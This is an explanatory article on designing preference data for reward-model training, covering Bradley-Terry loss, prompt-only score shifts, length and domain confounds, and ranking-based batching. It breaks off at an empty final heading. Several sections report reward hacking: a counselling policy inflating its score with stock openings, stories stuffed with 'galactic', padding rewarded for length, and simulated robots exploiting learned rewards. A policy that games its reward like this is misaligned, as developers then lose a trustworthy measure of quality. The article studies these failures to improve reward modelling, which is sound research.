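# Designing Preference Data for Reward-Model Training: Pairing, Batching, and the Length and Domain Confounds

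## Reward models, preference pairs and confounds

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. The prompt is everything a language model receives before it responds, including earlier turns of the conversation, and the response is the text it then produces. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements of which of two responses is better, so that preferred responses score higher. This is one step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages: developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its responses, and optimise the language model against that reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

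Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that comparisons are collected because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A comparison records which response won but not why. Any feature that differs between the two responses could explain the result, and the reward model learns whichever features best predict the labels.

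### From a reader's choice to a stored record

Suppose a person asks a language model how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth and gets two replies. One gives steps for hardening the wax with ice, scraping it off and ironing out the rest through paper. The other suggests a hot wash, and the person picks the first. Lambert writes that labellers in Anthropic's early work marked such choices on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Arena, a public site where users compare two models' responses, does allow ties.

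Most developers then discard the strength of the preference. According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, Meta kept it for Llama 2 by requiring a wider score gap where the annotators' preference was stronger, then dropped that requirement for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale. The remaining record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. If the conversation continues, it usually does so from the chosen response, and the next choice becomes a new record whose prompt contains the tablecloth question, the chosen answer and the person's next message.

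"Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the one it was compared with. Both responses could be wrong, and the record would look the same. The label can also come from sources other than ordinary annotators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task checks.

### From the record to a training step

A developer builds a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. In each training step, the model scores the prompt followed by the chosen response, then the same prompt followed by the rejected one.

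The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, that share equals the logistic function of the score difference:

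P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of chosen − score of rejected

Take scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 out of 10.11 is 0.73. The second route gives the same answer: d is 1.0, exp(−1) is 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is 0.73. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred)

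The loss for the tablecloth pair is 0.31. If the person had picked the other reply, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that averaging this loss over a dataset amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

| Score difference d | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
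| −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column, one minus the probability, scales how far the pair moves the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as implicit hard-example mining, because pairs that the model already orders correctly with confidence contribute almost nothing. Pairs that it orders wrongly contribute most, which is useful when the model is mistaken but harmful when the annotator mislabeled the pair.

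The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and adding the same number to the score of every response to one prompt (a prompt-only shift) does not change comparisons within that prompt. Lambert notes that developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. When a prompt has more than two responses, they typically keep all its pairs in the same batch.

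### What developers do with the scores

The policy is the language model that developers train or select to score highly on the reward model. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the policy produces several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. If four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the differences are +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. Over hundreds of steps, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including features unrelated to quality.

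For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models trained on preferences remain valuable for open-ended tasks such as clinical counselling and creative writing, where no program can check quality and written criteria miss much of it. But in their experiments, a counselling policy trained only on the reward model's score kept raising that score while its result on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. In the creative-writing run, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

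Developers give these models a similar role in their own training recipes. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran RLHF as the last of eight training stages, partly to limit how long the policy could exploit a learned reward. The stage raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also has a separate RLHF stage after training on verifiable rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". This shows that Anthropic still collects such judgements, but not how it uses them in training.

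An alternative to the scalar Bradley-Terry network is the generative reward model, a language model that writes its verdict as text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative models generalised better, whereas Lambert reports that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model evaluations. This disagreement matters less for data design than one might expect, because NVIDIA trained its generative model on preference pairs too, including a subset of Arena's. What a model can learn from a pair is therefore relevant to both kinds.

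### Three units of comparison

In the tablecloth example, the two responses are candidate next turns after the same conversation history. This is a same-prompt comparison, the usual kind. Because the prompt is the same, the annotator's preference comes from differences between the responses. The annotator does not see how the conversation would have continued after each response.

In a second design, the annotator chooses between two whole conversations. This captures effects that build up over several turns, such as when a tutor's dull early question leads the student to give a good explanation later. It also makes the label less precise, because the record does not show which turn determined the preference, and once the conversations diverge, their later responses answer different prompts. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) reported that, in simulated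 educational dialogues, policies trained on conversation-level preferences clearly beat those trained on single-turn preferences. The preferences came from Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, so the result concerns agreement with that model and provides little evidence about human preferences. More recently, Baldo and colleagues trained a policy over several turns with a simulated user and found that the longer horizon did not prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model.

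Annotators can also compare responses to two unrelated prompts, which is called a cross-prompt comparison. For example, they might judge whether the wax advice is a better answer to its question than a sonnet is to a request for one. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) collected such comparisons for responses that already had a "chosen" or "rejected" label from an ordinary same-prompt comparison. When a chosen response was paired with a rejected one from a different prompt, annotators preferred the rejected one 19% of the time and rated the two equal 28% of the time, so the original labels matched the new judgments in only about half the cases.

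Chang and colleagues warn against ranking datasets by their average reward-model scores, since Bradley-Terry scores have no shared zero across datasets. When they scored three public datasets with one reward model, rejected responses in the Arena data averaged 12.08, while chosen responses in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset of short conversations, averaged −4.23.

### Length as a confound

A confound is a feature that varies with the preference label, so the reward model may learn it instead of quality. Length is the standard example. Suppose the longer response wins 70 of 100 pairs. A network that used only which response was longer would reach its lowest loss by scoring the longer one 0.85 higher, the gap that corresponds to a probability of 0.70. It would order 70 of the pairs correctly without using their content.

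Length is also an artefact, meaning a feature of the response that can predict the label without reference to the prompt. Artefacts are easy to count. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length, blank lines for paragraphs, exclamation marks for enthusiasm and double asterisks for bold type. Correctness is not an artefact, because judging it requires knowing the question.

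Longer responses can win more often because annotators prefer length itself. These annotators choose the longer of two responses with the same content, perhaps because it looks more thorough. Their labels are then wrong by the developer's own standard, and even a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would favour padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several data-collection efforts in which annotators tended to pick the longer response, but they may have had reasons other than length.

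The longer responses may simply be better. The ice-and-iron reply is longer than "use a hot wash" because it contains the steps that work. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effects of length and content. They joined three copies of each GPT-4 answer, which tripled the length without adding information, and the tripled answers lost to the originals. Detailed answers, which did contain more information, beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But the judge was mostly GPT-4 rather than a person, and the tripled answers may have lost because they were so odd, so the experiment doesn't rule out a preference for subtler padding.

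The fault may instead lie in the reward model, which can use length as a shortcut even when the labels are sound. If good answers in the training data happened to be long, and length was easier to learn than completeness, the model can give a high score to a long reply with no content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for this with school mathematics questions, whose answers a writer can shorten or lengthen without making them wrong. An older reward model favoured verbose answers, while some state-of-the-art ones had overcorrected and penalised them. The paper's stated aim is that verbosity alone should never lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect response, which is a narrower requirement than indifference to length.

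All of these produce the same table of counts, but they need different remedies. If annotators like padding, the labels need correcting. If the model has learned to use length as a shortcut, it needs pairs in which the better response is not the longer one. If longer answers are better, suppressing length discards information. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to remove the effect of length, one by balancing the data and one by separating length from quality inside the model. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

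Telling the cases apart requires pairs in which people preferred the shorter response. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test set from Arena votes, keeping only pairs in which the longer response was at least 1.3 times as long as the shorter one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will do badly on this set. A good one will too, to a lesser extent, because selecting votes that go against the usual trend also picks up careless votes.

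### Domain

A domain is the kind of task or source that a prompt comes from, such as coding, open chat, safety or a particular dataset. The two responses in a same-prompt comparison share a domain, so the domain cannot by itself predict the winner. It can change which features go with winning, however, and a reward model may then treat features that win in one domain as signs of quality in every domain. In a cross-prompt comparison the domains can differ, and the model can learn directly that responses from one domain beat responses from another.

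Sources differ in how strongly their annotators favour particular traits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured this, with positive values for traits annotators preferred. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref and 0.26 in PRISM, two research datasets, but 0.16 in Arena data. Politeness scored 0.14 and 0.15 in the research datasets but 0.01, effectively no preference, in Arena.

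## Theory: what a set of comparisons can and cannot determine

Same-prompt comparisons can determine how far apart the scores of two responses should be, but they don't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. Length and domain cause a different problem, because even with unlimited data, a reward model can give weight to a feature that no annotator cared about.

### The prompt-only shift

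Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let b(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Adding b(x) to every score for that prompt changes the difference in a same-prompt comparison to

[r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The b(x) cancels in every same-prompt pair, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same, even if b takes a different value for each prompt. Collecting more same-prompt pairs can't distinguish the original scores from the shifted ones, because both fit any number of these pairs equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

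If the two tablecloth replies score 2.0 and 1.0, adding 5 to both leaves the first with the same 0.73 chance of winning. Suppose a sonnet written for a different prompt scores 1.5. With the original scores, the first tablecloth reply leads the sonnet by 0.5 and wins with probability 0.62. Adding 5 to only the tablecloth scores raises the difference to 5.5 and the probability to 0.996. The two versions of the reward model give very different probabilities for this comparison, even though they give the same probability for every same-prompt comparison.

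### Where the shift matters

Best-of-n sampling ranks responses to a single prompt, so the shift can't change which one scores highest. GRPO is unaffected too, because the group average it subtracts includes the shift.

Training with a penalty for drift is also safe, at least in principle. The usual objective is the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The policy that maximises it is

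π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) adds up the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), which leaves the policy unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this as a lemma. Its own method, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, depends on the same cancellation: nobody can compute Z(x), but it drops out when the method subtracts one response's implied reward from the other's.

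The argument assumes that the policy cannot influence which prompts it receives. In multi-turn training it can, because its first reply becomes part of the next prompt. If the developer sums the scores across turns, the policy can raise its total by steering the conversation towards prompts with high b(x), without answering any of them better.

Sharing an optimum also doesn't mean that training will run equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that policy updates can become noisy and unstable without a term that normalises the reward for each prompt. Normalising across a whole batch does not replace that term. For example, suppose a batch contains the two tablecloth replies, scored 2.0 and 1.0, and two sonnets, scored 1.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.56, puts the better tablecloth reply 1.79 above the worse one. Adding 5 to both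 tablecloth scores raises the standard deviation to 2.80 and shrinks the gap to 0.36. Both tablecloth replies now have positive values and both sonnets have negative ones, so the update raises the probability of the worse tablecloth reply along with the better one. Over many samples, these shared pushes roughly cancel, but the smaller gap remains and weakens the reward relative to the drift penalty.

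Problems are more obvious when a developer compares scores between prompts. Suppose the developer builds a fine-tuning set from every response that scores above 3. With the original scores, none of the four responses passes. After the shift, both tablecloth replies pass, including the one the person rejected. Ranking prompts by their average score, perhaps to find the difficult ones, fails for the same reason.

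*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra calibration step for applications that act on a single score, such as safety filters. If that step uses only the score, it can't undo a shift that varies by prompt, because it treats a 6.0 the same way whether it came from the tablecloth question or the sonnet request. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead adds absolute information by training on labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. Adding the labels changed the average score across four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. Such a small change is unsurprising if the benchmarks mostly test rankings within a prompt, where an absolute scale gives no advantage.

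### The comparison graph

We can see which scores a dataset connects by drawing a point for each response, together with its prompt, and a line between any two points that an annotator compared. Score differences add up along the lines. If A should score 1.0 above B, and B should score 0.5 above C, then A should score 1.5 above C, even if nobody compared A with C.

Where no path connects two points, the comparisons alone give no information about their difference. A dataset of 1,000 prompts with only same-prompt comparisons splits into at least 1,000 disconnected pieces, each with its own free constant. Collecting more responses per prompt makes the pieces larger but does not join them. Joining 1,000 pieces takes at least 999 cross-prompt comparisons. Once all the pieces are connected, an analyst can set the one remaining constant by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active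 Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all the scores to sum to zero.

In the running example, one cross-prompt pair would be enough to compare scores across the two prompts. If annotators prefer the better tablecloth reply to the better sonnet 62% of the time, the tablecloth reply scores 0.5 higher. The two replies to each prompt are 1.0 apart, so the worse tablecloth reply must also score 0.5 above the worse sonnet. But a dataset usually contains one vote per pair, which shows which reply won but not how often it would win. Even 100 votes would leave a standard error of about five percentage points, which corresponds to a gap between 0.3 and 0.7.

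A reward model also connects the pieces by using one network to score every response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that reward modelling depends on this sharing. On the Arena site, 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, so an analyst could estimate each model's score separately. A preference dataset often compares each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The network therefore has to predict scores from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way recovers the true score differences as the number of comparisons grows, assuming that the true score is a smooth function of features the network receives and that training gets close to the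 lowest possible loss.

This guarantee concerns pairs like those in the training data. If these are all same-prompt pairs, a feature of the prompt alone, such as whether it asks for code, has the same value for both responses and cancels out. In a linear model, its weight would get no gradient and would keep its initial value. A deep network still gives responses to coding prompts some reward level relative to responses to poem requests, but that level is a by-product of its starting weights, its architecture and what it learned about other features, and no annotator's judgement supports it.

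In the proof, comparisons between responses of similar quality also give more accurate score differences, because recovering a difference means inverting the logistic function, which magnifies errors more when one response is strongly preferred. When the true probability that a response is preferred is 0.50, an error of one percentage point changes the difference by 0.04. When it is 0.98, the same error changes it by about 0.5. Cross-prompt pairs tend to differ more in score, which increases this magnification but also leads Sun and colleagues to expect annotators to label them more accurately.

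### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the limits for a more general setting, in which an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, and each step adds a token of the response. A reward function is only partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues treat this ambiguity as harmless for a given use when all those functions lead to the same result. For example, reward functions that differ only by a prompt-only shift select the same response in best-of-n sampling.

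If people could compare any fragments of behaviour, including single steps and empty fragments, their choices would determine the reward of every possible step. An empty fragment has a reward of zero, which gives the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack. If people compare only complete runs, reward can be shifted between steps without changing their choices, provided that the total for every run changes by the same constant. Their choices also don't constrain the rewards of steps that no run can reach.

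The theorem for complete runs leaves one undetermined constant, shared by all starting states, because it allows comparisons between runs with different starting states, which correspond to cross-prompt pairs. If people compare only runs with the same starting state, each starting state has its own undetermined constant because of the cancellation shown above.

The results assume unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The second assumption matters because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two responses' scores are. A person who always picked the better response would produce the same record whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10, so the comparisons would show only the order. Best-of-n sampling needs only the order, but the KL-penalised policy above also needs the distances, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If people's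 mistakes don't follow the formula, a reward model can order responses correctly and still change the policy too much or too little.

### How length gets weight when annotators ignore it

The free constants affect how scores compare between prompts. Length can distort the scores within a prompt, even if the annotators judge only quality. A linear approximation shows how this happens.

For pairs of responses to the same prompt, let q be the difference in quality and l the difference in length, each scaled to have a variance of one. Annotators choose by q alone, but better responses tend to be longer, and the correlation between q and l is 0.4. The reward model can't observe q, but its internal features provide an imperfect measure, m = q + e, where the error e has a variance of one and is unrelated to quality or length. The variance of m is therefore 2, half of which comes from quality, so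 the reliability of m is 0.5.

Suppose the model predicts quality as a·l + b·m. Least squares, used here in place of the logistic loss, chooses the weights that leave the prediction error uncorrelated with both inputs:

a + 0.4b = 0.4

0.4a + 2b = 1

The solution is a = 0.4/1.84 = 0.22 and b = 0.84/1.84 = 0.46. Length gets a positive weight because it carries information about the part of quality that m misses. Among pairs with the same measured difference, the longer response is better on average.

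For a correlation c and an error variance v, the weights are

a = cv / (1 + v − c²) and b = (1 − c²) / (1 + v − c²)

Both c and v are factors in the numerator of a, so the length weight is zero if quality and length are uncorrelated or if the measure is perfect.

| Correlation of quality and length | Reliability of the measure | Weight on length | Weight on measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
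| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.46 |

The model would reach these weights with unlimited data, so a larger sample from the same source doesn't remove the length weight. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't expose it either, because the model that uses length does better on the test. Measured quality alone explains 50% of the variance in true quality, and adding length raises this to 54%.

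Annotators in this example don't value length for its own sake, yet removing length from the model would still lower its accuracy on the original data. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to remove length that lowered accuracy, but those drops don't show that annotators valued length for its own sake.

The harm comes when a policy is trained to maximize the score, because the policy can add words without adding quality. One standard deviation of padding raises the score by 0.22, about half the 0.46 that an equal improvement in true quality adds on average, but padding is probably much easier to produce.

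Averaging several reward models wouldn't help if they all learned the same weight. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared similar errors. The paper also found that training a policy against one reward model could fail to improve its score from another model trained on the same data. A prompt-only shift can't explain this, since it changes a policy's average score by the same amount before and after training. The models must have ranked responses to the same prompt differently. More recent reward models have not solved the problem, as Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy showed in 2026.

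### Why same-prompt pairs only partly control for domain

Suppose that responses in domain d have an average score A_d, and that annotators in that domain have a taste for length, t_d. The score of a response is then A_d + t_d·length + quality. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference is

t_d · (length₁ − length₂) + (quality₁ − quality₂)

Comparing two responses within a domain cancels the domain's average reward but not its preference about length. For example, if fiction readers value an extra 100 words at +0.5 and programmers value them at −0.3, comparisons in each domain will still reflect that domain's preference.

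A network that learned a separate length preference for each domain would fit both well, but one that learned a single preference for all prompts would learn a mixture of the two. If the data is 80% fiction and 20% code, with equally varied lengths, the linear approximation gives a length weight of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.34, so the model would reward longer code even though programmers wanted it shorter. Changing the mix of domains would change this weight even if nobody's preferences changed.

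Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same distinction. They note that a prompt's effect drops out if it only adds to the score, but argue that it rarely does. In their example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. They do not measure how often such effects occur.

### Causal confusion

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens when a reward model relies on features that only correlate with the goal. They used three simulated robot tasks and generated preferences from a known reward function. They trained reward models on 52,326 pairs, then trained two policies for each task, one on the learned reward and one on the true reward.

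| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot approached the patient from the front in nearly all the training examples. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have favoured moving it closer to the mouth. This worked on the test pairs, but the trained robot could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the failing policies above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward, not the policy training.

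A separate version of the feeding task resembles the length example. Tien and colleagues left the food's position out of the reward model's input, although the preferences depended on it. The model gave more weight to the remaining features, including joint movements irrelevant to the true reward. The robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4% because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either.

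Noisy preferences also made the policies much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. This doesn't follow from the linear example, where flipping 10% of the labels at random would shrink both weights in proportion and leave the relative importance of length unchanged. Tien and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on limited data, where noise can also affect which features the network learns. Their study contains no theorem, and its success rates don't carry over to language models, which are very different from its small networks and robot tasks. It does show that a reward can have high accuracy on held-out pairs and still fail under optimisation.

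### When a correlation can support a causal conclusion

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when preference data can show how changing a feature of a response, such as its length, would affect an annotator's choice. They borrow methods that statisticians use to estimate the effects of medical treatments. The "treatment" is the prompt with its two responses, and the outcome is the annotator's choice.

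They prove that the data identifies the difference between two responses' rewards under three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make for that prompt and pair. Unconfoundedness means that nothing unobserved influences both which texts an annotator sees and how they judge them. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. Even under these assumptions, the data does not identify the absolute rewards, because of the prompt-only shift.

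No dataset can cover every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of underlying features determines the reward, and require only that every combination of those features can occur. Even this requirement is hard to meet when length is one of the features, because complete answers usually need some elaboration. Answers that are both complete and concise are rare, so the data contains few examples that could separate completeness from length.

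They measured how much such gaps reduce accuracy using UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. They defined a reward that depended one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions, then varied the correlation between the two in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two qualities were negatively correlated, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The full dataset has a correlation of 0.63, so a high correlation is realistic.

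Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a shortage of informative examples, which more data could in principle correct because every combination still occurs. But more data is enough only if the model can recover the underlying features accurately. The model in the length example can't, and the unwanted weight remains no matter how much data is added.

Confounding through the annotators is harder to notice. In many datasets, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. Medical experts might ask technical questions and also prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model could then learn that technical questions call for jargon, although a layperson asking the same question would want something else. Pairing responses to the same prompt does not prevent this.

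To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which one set of prompts is judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for each set under the other standard. The reward models, which came in three designs, received the intended standard as an input. When each standard appeared only with its own prompts during training, as in the original dataset, all three designs scored below 55% on the swapped combinations of prompts and standards, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more swapped combinations, and improved further with a design that used a separate output for each standard and discouraged the shared features from encoding the type of prompt.

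These models were given the standard each label followed, but ordinary preference records rarely include it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators for their reasons, or inferring their aims from other information about them. They also recommend assigning prompts to annotators at random and deliberately varying individual features of the responses. Developers of artificial preference pairs vary length and style in this way.

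## Developers' reports: grouping and batching comparisons

The theory above treats every comparison as a separate observation. In practice, a labeller who has read a prompt often compares several responses to it. The developer then has to decide whether to train on those comparisons together, how much weight to give each prompt, and how often to train the reward model on the same response.

### A ranking as one batch element

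To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each response can be paired with K − 1 others, and K(K − 1) counts every pair twice.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit: it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They then made all the pairs from one prompt a single batch element, the unit of data that enters a training step whole. The loss for one element is

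loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ ln σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over all the pairs in the ranking. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs.

| | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Pairs that include a given response | 3 | 8 |
| Forward passes if each pair is scored separately | 12 | 72 |
| Forward passes if the ranking is scored together | 4 | 9 |
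| Weight of each pair in the prompt's loss | 1/6 | 1/36 |

A forward pass is one run of the network over a prompt and a response. Grouping saves passes because the network scores each response once, and that score is used in every pair that includes the response. The paper counts one pass per pair, so its figures for scoring pairs separately are 6 and 36 passes. Packing several responses into one sequence is a separate formatting choice.

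Shuffling comparisons can lead to overfitting because each of the K responses to a prompt can take part in K − 1 separate updates. The top response of nine is "chosen" in all eight of its pairs, and the bottom one is "rejected" in all eight. After a few updates, the network can lower its loss by memorising each response's usual label. Ouyang and colleagues note that their reward model tended to overfit after one epoch (one pass through the data), so repeating responses within an epoch also caused overfitting. When a prompt's comparisons are grouped into one batch element, all eight comparisons involving a response contribute to a single update.

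Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the number of pairs keeps prompts with more responses from contributing more to the total loss. Without this division, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

OpenAI claims that grouping "achieves much improved validation accuracy and log loss" but gives no figures alongside the claim, so readers can't check the size of the improvement. Grouping also changed both the number of updates per response and the weight of each prompt. A developer could separate these effects by splitting each ranking of four responses into two pairs with no response in common. This would prevent repeated updates on the same response without grouping, but it would discard four of the six pairs.

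### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent

A ranking of four responses determines six pairwise comparisons, but some of these follow from others. If the labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Four responses therefore have only 24 possible rankings, while six independent choices between two options have 64 possible outcomes. For nine responses, a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent choices could carry up to 36 bits.

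The pairs also share mistakes, because a labeller who overlooks an error in response A may rank it too high, which can give several of A's pairs the wrong label. A labeller's personal taste also affects several pairs at once. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so another person might well have ordered some of the responses differently.

The number of pairs can exaggerate how much information a dataset contains. InstructGPT's reward-model data had about 33,000 training prompts, which would produce between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs at four to nine responses each. The number of prompts better indicates how many different situations the training data covers, and the number of labellers better indicates how many people's preferences it reflects.

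### Pairwise and listwise losses

A developer can also model the whole ranking instead of splitting it into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings by treating each one as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of all the responses still available.

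Suppose responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, so their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is

(7.39 / 11.11) × (2.72 / 3.72) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

The negative logarithm of this probability gives a listwise loss of 0.72. The pairwise method multiplies the probabilities of three results, 0.73 for A over B, 0.88 for A over C and 0.73 for B over C, which gives 0.47. Because it treats the results as independent, it assigns 13% of the probability to circular outcomes that no ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

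The two losses also change the scores differently. If four responses start with equal scores, the pairwise loss raises the best as strongly as it lowers the worst, in the proportions +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The listwise loss gives +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so it lowers the worst response more than it raises the best. This difference follows from the listwise loss's assumption that people choose from the top down, which doesn't hold for a labeller who starts by throwing out the worst response.

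*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both the pairwise and listwise methods converge on the true reward as the number of rankings grows. The listwise estimate has less variance in large samples, so it needs fewer rankings for the same precision. It also had the smaller error in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items, and its advantage was larger with nine items.

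The proof assumes that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. The simulations used three random features. A real reward model learns its features during training, and the analysis doesn't cover overfitting of the kind OpenAI reported. The result therefore supports the view that InstructGPT's pairwise loss is sound but wastes some information. It doesn't show that a listwise loss would have produced a better reward model. Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to rank more than seven options, a limit that InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded.

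Neither loss makes up for comparisons missing from a dataset. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best available, however many comparisons the developer collects. The sampling covers some responses poorly, so one of them can be chosen because its reward is overestimated. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate fixes the problem, and they suggest that penalties for drifting from the original policy do something similar. Another remedy is to collect new pairs whose responses differ in ways that earlier pairs rarely did. In the length example, these would be pairs where the more complete answer is shorter.

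### What other developers compared

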